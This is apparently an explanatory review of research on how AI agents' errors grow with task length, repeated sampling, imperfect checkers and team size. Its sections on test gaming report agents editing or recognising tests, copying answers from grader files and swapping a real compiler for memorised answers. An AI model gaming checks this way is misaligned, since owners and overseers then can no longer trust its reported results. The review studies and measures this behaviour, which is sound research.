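Both formulas assume that the error rate per step stays the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that they only had to carry out simple steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their own earlier ones. The paper showed this by varying the number of errors in the record of previous turns. Larger models also showed this effect, but letting a model reason before answering largely removed it.

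An agent's error rate can rise after each error it leaves uncorrected, so a spreadsheet with one wrong figure early on may end up with more errors than a 2% error rate suggests.

Zhao's experiments show that reasoning models have a related weakness: they are less likely to get the same opening steps right when the task is longer. Zhao gave them a starting number and two lists, and asked them to multiply by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other at each step. Each of the 100 problems had a short version and a version twice as long that began with the same steps. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Zhao tested gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps, and the share of runs with the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version.

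The longer lists in the instructions caused most of the drop, though on gpt-oss-20b they explained only about half of it. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added just 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of what these models can read. These were small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the sizes of the drops may not carry over to agents. But the result undermines the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which every estimate in the previous discussion of rising and falling risk relies on.

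Albayaydh and colleagues report a much larger drop in agents that browse the web. Success rates fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history, even though the relevant information was still available. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. Coding agents in long conversations similarly reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

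Restarting partway through a long task can reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its failure rate returned to that of a short task. Someone has to supply that correct value, which in practice means checking the work halfway.

Under Ord's formula, such checks save a lot of work. An agent with a 27-hour horizon needs four attempts on average to complete a 54-hour task, or 216 hours' worth of work. If a checker approves each half separately, the agent needs an average of two attempts at each half, or 108 hours' worth in total. With four checked quarters, the total falls to about 76 hours. This assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Zhao notes that in METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the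 runs were independent.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

How much a second attempt helps depends on whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in an agent's average behaviour, so an agent that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Variance is the error from differences between runs. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and the researchers call the share due to variance error-incoherence.

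For a coding task, suppose an agent passes a particular test in a share *p* of its runs:

- error = 1 − *p*
- squared bias = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)
- error-incoherence = variance ÷ error = *p*

For a single test, the share is the chance that another run would pass. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a rerun would pass a test the agent has just failed. A high share means that failures are unpredictable, but also that trying again is more likely to work.

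Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-Bench, in which agents fix real software problems and unit tests check the result. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that minimises a mathematical function step by step. In every task, variance made up a larger share of the models' error on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions.

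Reasoning is usually longer on harder questions, so comparing runs across different questions doesn't by itself show that length matters. The researchers therefore compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. On both the science questions and SWE-Bench, variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors in the longer runs were less predictable.

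Variance can make up a growing share of an agent's error even as the total error falls. In an invented example, total error falls from 0.30 to 0.15, with variance falling from 0.12 to 0.09 and the rest of the error from 0.18 to 0.06. Variance's share rises from 40% to 60% because variance fell proportionally less than the rest.

The comparison also doesn't show that more resources make agents erratic. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets on the science questions, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs, and it went in the opposite direction. A likely reason is that an agent keeps going when it gets into difficulty, so a long run is often a symptom of trouble. An unusually long run is therefore some reason to worry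 about that run, but no reason to conclude that a smaller budget would have prevented the problem. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct themselves, but they did not test this.

More reasoning can still make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, while others contained misleading patterns in data or required models to keep track of many constraints. As they reasoned longer, Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed. Because Gema and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts, their results show that the harm occurs, but not how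 common it is. The effect depends on the task, since a team that included some of the same researchers found the gains on the science questions.

Averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors much more reliably than longer reasoning does. Hägele and colleagues pooled up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number pooled, while bias stayed the same. But averaging usually isn't possible for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo actions such as bank transfers and try again from the same starting point.

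Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to fail more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements partly support this, since variance did not disappear in larger models. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. But their measure doesn't account for severity, and a small share of consistent errors could cause most of the damage. They also believe that none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does, they worry that consistent errors would dominate as models improve, and averaging more answers would not remove those errors.

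## Does more searching find right answers or convincing wrong ones?

Averaging several answers works for multiple-choice questions but not for computer programs. If an agent makes 50 attempts at a program, someone has to pick one, usually with an automatic checker such as a set of tests. More attempts produce more correct programs, but also more incorrect ones that might pass the checker.

### An imperfect checker

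Suppose a share *p* of an agent's attempts at a task are right. The checker passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until an attempt passes or the budget runs out. Then:

wrong answers accepted ÷ right answers accepted = *f* · (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *f* is 5%, the ratio is 0.05 on an easy task where half of the attempts are right, so about 95% of accepted answers are right. On a hard task where 1% of attempts are right, the ratio is 4.95, and about 17% of accepted answers are right.

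The formula does not include the number of attempts. On the hard task, a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing an accepted right answer and about a 5% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. With 50 attempts, those chances rise to about 16% and 79%. Both grow sixteenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

The ratio does change for an owner with a mixture of tasks. This table assumes 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones.

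| Attempts allowed per task | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong per right | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 11.3 | 0.24 | 35.7 |
| 50 | 55.6 | 42.0 | 0.76 | 13.6 |

By the fourth attempt, the agent has an accepted answer for 95% of the easy tasks, so almost all the answers the checker accepts later are for hard tasks. The ratio gets worse with a larger budget only because the agent spends more of its attempts on harder tasks. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is four attempts, and the owner is worse off with 50 attempts than with one.

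Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected 200 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and accepted the first attempt that passed the standard tests. They then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong, because the problems still unsolved after a few attempts were the hard ones. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing were free. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for some models and gently for others, and they could not explain this difference.

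The same year, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) showed the appeal of repeated attempts. With one attempt per problem, an open model produced fixes that passed the tests for 15.9% of a set of real software issues. With 250 attempts, at least one fix passed for 56% of them. But the tests were the only measure of success, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as right.

Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the best method of choosing among the answers, whether by majority vote or learned score, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting returns the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more votes only confirm it.

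### Paying for more checks

An owner could instead spend some of the extra budget on checking. For 95% of accepted answers on the hard task to be right, the checker could pass at most about 1 in 1,900 wrong answers, rather than 1 in 20. Three independent checks that each pass 1 in 20 wrong answers would be more than enough, since together they would pass 1 in 8,000.

Extra checks help less when they are not independent. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a program used tests written by a model to choose among 64 candidate solutions to problems stated with a false premise. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 reduced the rate of avoidable wrong choices by at most about 3 percentage points, because the added tests shared the false premise and repeated the same mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated checks by one checker as correlated votes and gives the exact condition under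 which further checks stop helping and start to hurt.

### Keeping the highest score

Many checkers give a score instead of a pass or fail, and the owner keeps the highest-scoring attempt. More attempts can then make the result worse, even on a single task, because the winning score is often too high. Chance alone can inflate a score, as it did for two of METR's agents, whose speed-ups vanished on re-testing.

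Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true quality of the chosen answer changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they treated a large model's score as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller models to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher, then used each small model to choose the best of *n* answers.

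Choosing from more answers moves the result further from what the model would typically write. The standard measure of this shift, KL divergence, is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as its square root, Gao and colleagues found that:

gain in true quality = *d* · (*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* is how fast quality improves at first, and *β* is how strongly further selection reduces it. Both depend on the small model. True quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

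Suppose the peak comes at *d* = 2. Choosing the best of 10 answers then gives 83% of the greatest possible gain, and choosing the best of about 147 gives all of it. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives only 66%, even though the chosen answer scores higher. Quality declines slowly with this kind of selection, returning to its starting level only at about 24 million answers, so the wasted computing may be a bigger problem than the lost quality.

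Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any the small scoring model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the score does not explain the decline, because if the score were true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Larger scoring models and more training data reduced the problem. Using a larger model to write the answers did not make it worse, though they tried only two sizes.

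An imperfect score doesn't always make true quality peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing from more of them does no harm. The harm depends on whether the score's mistakes favour the answers that selection picks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for this kind of selection and under mild conditions, true quality changes direction at most once. An owner who can see true quality start to fall after a peak therefore has no reason to continue, but most owners cannot see true quality.

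### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied scores that omit something people value. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100.

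Suppose the company tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. With invented starting levels, the outcome is:

| | Start | Best point | Full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement, each | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity and wellbeing, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Score given to the system | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| True value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes good trades, because revenue and engagement are scarce, but it keeps trading after this stops being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system reaches a stable state, it will have driven everything its goal omits to the lowest possible level.

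Their main theorem gives conditions under which this leads to disaster. Fully optimising an incomplete goal ends at least as badly as any outcome one names, provided that an omitted quantity can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that people want more of everything on the list and that limited resources force trade-offs. It also assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. In the table, nothing can fall below zero, so the final loss is small.

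The theorem describes an agent that pursues a fixed goal to its limit, while real agents stop when they finish or run out of budget. It therefore gives a reason to expect a turning point but doesn't show whether a given budget reaches it. Besides stopping the agent early, designers could have it leave the quantities omitted from its goal unchanged. Every gain in its score would then be a real gain, but designers would have to protect things they forgot to list. People can also revise the goal at regular intervals, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough between reviews.

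### How often agents game their tests

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents pass a test without doing the intended work. None both varied an agent's whole budget and counted real and false successes on the same tasks at each budget level, so none gives a clean ratio of errors to useful output.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) comes close to testing this. It altered the tests for real software problems to contradict the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Letting agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures, raised the pass rate on the unaltered problems from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the altered ones from 33% to 38%. For any fixed mixture of the two kinds of problem, cheats per ordinary pass rose by 11%. This increase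 is small, and it reflects the combined effect of more attempts and feedback.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise in an appendix on an earlier study. Agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then tested whether it sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with a kernel that looked faster but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100 steps, an elasticity of 0.34.

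A kernel that makes no difference to training may be useless but harmless, and the share of kernels that really helped may have risen too. The study gives an overall rate of 73.8% for runs of 100 steps, which doesn't match the 57.8%, so the two rates must have been counted differently.

In the main SpecBench experiments, agents wrote 30 pieces of software from scratch, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, and the hidden tests combined those features. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several set-ups it grew. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

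Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, which is closer to unfinished work than to cheating. An owner who relies on the visible tests would accept both. The gap also grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase, though with a lot of scatter.

Harder tasks also lead to more gaming when their length stays the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. Every model gamed the harder versions more often, with the rate rising from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzle games and found that most of the five models tested used them more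 as the puzzles got harder.

In both experiments, though, some of the added difficulty came from a smaller budget. Thaman's harder tasks had tighter limits on time and memory, and Roth and colleagues made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses. More resources for the same task might therefore reduce gaming, because the agent would have enough to solve it honestly. But more time also helps agents find shortcuts. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, the models that gamed the task often started only after several games, and then almost always did it again.

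Better checking had a much larger effect than extra attempts did in ImpossibleBench. Thaman cut gaming from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the grader's files and verifying intermediate steps, and the success rate stayed at about 83%. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty task to a person, which cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%. Adding visible tests helped less reliably. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

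### When the checker is exact

A proof checker removes most of this problem. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. This makes *f* zero in the formula, so the ratio of wrong to right answers is zero for any number of attempts. A harder theorem takes more attempts and wastes more computing, but it doesn't lead Lean to accept more false proofs. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their limit for this reason.

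AI had produced major results of this kind by late 2026. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The checker would have rejected any failed attempts along the way. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

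An exact checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, so people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. It also doesn't check whether earlier work has been properly credited. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not been.

Few kinds of work have a checker like this. Software tests can miss bugs, and no program can certify that a market forecast or a reply to a customer is right.

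## Do more agents multiply mistakes?

When no exact checker exists, a company can have agents check each other's work. It can also split a job among several agents so that each has less to do. Either way, the company pays for several agents, and one agent's mistake can spoil work that the others did correctly.

The best-known controlled comparison of agent teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. They kept the tasks, instructions, tools and total compute the same, and varied the model and the structure of the team. They eventually tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

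### Five structures, six kinds of work

The simplest structure was a single agent that did everything and could see its whole record. In an independent team, three agents worked without communicating, and a final step combined their results. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned work to three agents and reviewed their work, for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds and settled on an answer. A hybrid team had a coordinator, and its agents could also exchange some messages directly.

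The table shows how much each benchmark's best and worst team structure changed the success rate, relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
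| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software fixes | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third assesses its operations. When a coordinator combined their findings, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action depends on, so agents that each hold part of the plan interfere with each other. Independent agents succeeded only 17% of the time.

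With a coordinator, failures per success on financial analysis fell from 1.87 to 0.58. With independent agents, failures per success on planning rose from 0.76 to 4.9. If all failures do equal damage and all successes have equal value, the ratio of losses to useful output fell by more than two thirds on financial analysis and rose more than sixfold on planning.

Across all six benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancelled for teams whose agents communicated, which averaged success rates of 45.2% to 47.7%, against 46.6% for a single agent. Only teams whose agents worked independently did clearly worse, at 37.0%. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports a much larger loss on programming than Kim and colleagues found, with the best coding agents losing nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

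### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. It implies that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because the overhead of coordination then exceeds what the team can gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the problems alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4, which was above the threshold, solved 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in teams.

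The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, all from SWE-Bench Verified and TerminalBench. But each success rate came from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error was about 20 percentage points.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. The threshold comes from a term that measures how the effect of team size changes with the single agent's success rate. When Kim and colleagues corrected for the tendency of results from the same benchmark to resemble each other, that term's *p*-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The single agent's success rate remained a strong predictor (*p* = 0.004), but this mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for a team.

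In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the 45% threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. It is more useful as a warning against adding agents to a task that one agent handles well than as a reason to add them to other tasks. On TerminalBench, for example, single agents scored far below 45%, yet centralised teams did worse than single agents.

The equation as a whole explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. It did less well on three newer models, where it always predicted that the hybrid structure would be best and was wrong each time.

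### Dividing a budget is not the same as enlarging it

Kim and colleagues matched compute, so they tested dividing a fixed budget among more agents, not enlarging the budget. The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, while AISI's hacking agents could use up to 50 million tokens. Three agents sharing 4,800 tokens have 1,600 each and must use some of them for messages.

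Coordination takes up more of a fixed budget as the team grows. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. In a fitted curve, the number of turns rose with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. A larger budget might have partly eased this constraint.

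The token budgets may not have matched exactly. The preprint states that all systems used the same total number of reasoning tokens, but it also reports about three times as many successes per token for single agents as for centralised teams. The two had almost identical success rates, so these claims can't both be true if they refer to the same tokens.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that a coordinator held this to 4.4 times. They described amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. People cite the study most often for the 17.2 figure, and a reader could easily conclude from it that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as often as one agent.

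Single agents already failed 53.4% of the time, so a team could fail at most 1.87 times as often. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. For the three kinds of team that communicated, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.03.

Kim and colleagues calculated the 17.2 by analysing the tokens in execution traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. It therefore describes errors within the record of a run, not failed tasks. The results were very different when they counted factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, while teams that communicated made 22.7% fewer on average.

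In the preprint's regression, amplification had no significant effect on success after controlling for the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.658). The regression could hardly have isolated such an effect, because amplification took only five values, one for each structure, and Kim and colleagues used the same five on every benchmark. Any other difference between the structures could produce the same pattern.

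The journal version keeps a narrower claim that structures with higher amplification tend to do worse where a single agent already does well. This result remains statistically significant after correcting for similar results within a benchmark (*p* = 0.030). In the preprint, it was not significant after a separate correction for testing 19 coefficients at once.

On average, errors still outgrew output in independent teams, but modestly. Failures per success rose from 1.15 to 1.70 with no increase in the budget. If all failures did equal damage, the ratio of losses to output was about 49% higher.

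Teams also fail in different ways. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, affected 1.8% of centralised runs and 12.4% of hybrid ones. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on airline customer service. Single agents did or offered something the airline's policy forbade in 27 of 415 successful runs (6.5%), and teams did so in 17 of 332 (5.1%). But teams had a fifth fewer successes because they more often exhausted their limits or failed to act. When the count also included things an agent should have done but didn't, the rates for single agents and teams were level.

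### When every part has to be right

A simple probability model explains how small errors can add up in a team. Suppose a job has four subtasks, each with a 5% chance of error, and the result is right only if all four are. If errors are independent, then with *n* subtasks and an error chance *p* for each:

chance that the job fails = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

Now suppose a coordinator catches and fixes a share *d* of the errors, here 70%. Each subtask's remaining error chance is 1.5%:

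chance that the job fails = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n* = 1 − 0.985^4 ≈ 5.9%

Banu (2026) derives both formulas in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* and proves that the job can't fail more than *n* times as often as one subtask. In this example, it fails 3.7 times as often without a coordinator and 1.2 times as often with one. Three workers therefore can't produce an amplification of 17.2 in this sense, and Banu warns against reading Kim and colleagues' figures into the formulas.

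But a single agent that did all four subtasks with the same accuracy would also fail 18.5% of the time. The risk grows with the number of subtasks that must all be right, whoever does them. Splitting the job among agents makes it riskier if information gets lost between them, and safer if someone checks the subtasks. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that when agents work on different subtasks, one agent's success can't make up for another's failure.

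How the parts fit together matters more than the number of agents. If each part is useful on its own, four agents produce 0.2 bad parts and 3.8 good ones on average. If a bad part does as much damage as a good part adds value, the ratio of loss to output is 0.05, the same as for one agent doing one part. The ratio rises to 0.23 if one bad part ruins the whole job. A 20-part job of this kind fails 64% of the time without a coordinator and 26% of the time with one.

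Real teams may catch fewer errors than the 70% assumed here. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed team runs and found that failures to repair, verify and agree explained more than isolated first errors did. In a third of the runs, agents failed to recover because they stuck to an earlier answer.

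A coordinator may reduce ordinary mistakes but leave a team highly vulnerable to corrupted messages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Flat teams still succeeded 53% of the time, because the correct information could reach its destination by another route. Chains and hierarchies succeeded about 3% of the time. In 21% of the failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem.

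### Copies that make the same mistake

Several agents can instead do the same task and vote. If their errors are independent, a majority vote removes most of them. But copies of one model have the same training and often the same instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, model this with a single number, *ρ*. With probability *ρ*, all the agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Otherwise they err independently. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is wrong this often:

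| Agents voting | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*ρ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

When agents share errors, the error rate can't fall below *ρ* times one agent's error rate, however many copies vote. Going from 3 to 11 agents almost quadruples the cost but removes less than a third of the errors.

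Copies of an agent can behave very similarly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a program for rendering images. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

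Using different models might make errors less alike, but a weaker model can hurt the team's performance more than this helps it. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

Large teams face a further problem, because no model can read unlimited messages. If one agent can read every answer, combining them all in one place is at least as good as any other arrangement. Beyond that size, a team needs layers, in which small groups vote and pass their decisions upwards. Liu, Kong and Pei show that each layer multiplies a small margin over guessing by about:

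*α* = *γ* · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) · *g*)

Here *γ* is one minus twice the chance that an agent misreads a vote, and *g* is the factor by which a majority vote multiplies a small margin when the votes are independent. For groups of three, *g* is 1.5. If *α* is above 1, adding layers improves the decision up to a limit. If *α* is 1 or below, each layer weakens the signal, and the final decision approaches a coin toss as layers are added. With groups of three and *ρ* at 0.5, this happens when agents misread at least 10% of votes. With *ρ* at 0.8, misreading about 4.5% is enough.

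A team that avoids collapse can still be a worse use of compute than a single agent. While margins are small, adding 1% more agents raises a layered team's margin by about (log *α* ÷ log *b*)%, where *b* is the size of each group. The team can do better only if 1% more compute would raise a single agent's margin by less than this. With groups of three, *ρ* at 0.5 and perfect communication, the team's gain is about 0.2%. If the single agent's gain is larger, the owner should give the compute to that agent.

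Liu, Kong and Pei tested these boundaries only in simulations that follow the model's own assumptions. The model also covers agents that vote on one question, not agents that divide a project among themselves. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure (shared errors and lost messages) than for predicting how a particular team will perform.

### Teams that really do get bigger

Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, more closely resemble a company running more agents on a larger total budget. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

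The coordinated team used about 102,000 tokens per flaw it found, and the independent agents used 310,000. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. If we count only flaws in the core code, the team used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both would have found more than running either alone.

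The number of flaws the team found grew roughly in proportion to the tokens it used. In this kind of work, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't invalidate the flaws that others find. We can learn less about errors from these results, because Anthropic did not report how many findings the deciding agent rejected, and that agent could itself be wrong.

Building a single program together was harder. Anthropic tested five models by having teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game. With the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that became part of the game fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but finished few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

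Newer models merged most of their changes even in large teams. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview did this largely by avoiding their teammates' files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, merged a high share of its changes while also working substantially on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. None of the games was any good, so merged changes are a poor measure of useful output here. They do show that wasted work can grow with team size under one model and barely grow under another.

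Better models may not fix every problem of this kind. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models that were told to help teammates and lost nothing by doing so, and found that capability did not predict cooperation. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts divided among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

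The most extreme waste came from agents that had no way to coordinate. Anthropic asked them to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Frequent requests might be harmless from one agent, but they clog the system when every copy sends them. Using several agents can also cause a new kind of damage, because agents with incompatible instructions can sabotage each other's work.

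### Group size can change the decision itself

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used a simple game to vary group size over a much wider range. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The group usually settles on one word, even though nothing rewards group-wide agreement.

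The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of thousands of agents. Running the models directly gave closely matching results. Across 11 pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one where there had been none, and sometimes reversed it. With the pair "her" and "his", agents had nearly the same initial tendencies whichever model they used, yet groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his".

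Adding agents made the outcome more predictable, but didn't bring it closer to what the agents had individually preferred. For a given combination of model and words, every group above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination and about 10,000 for another.

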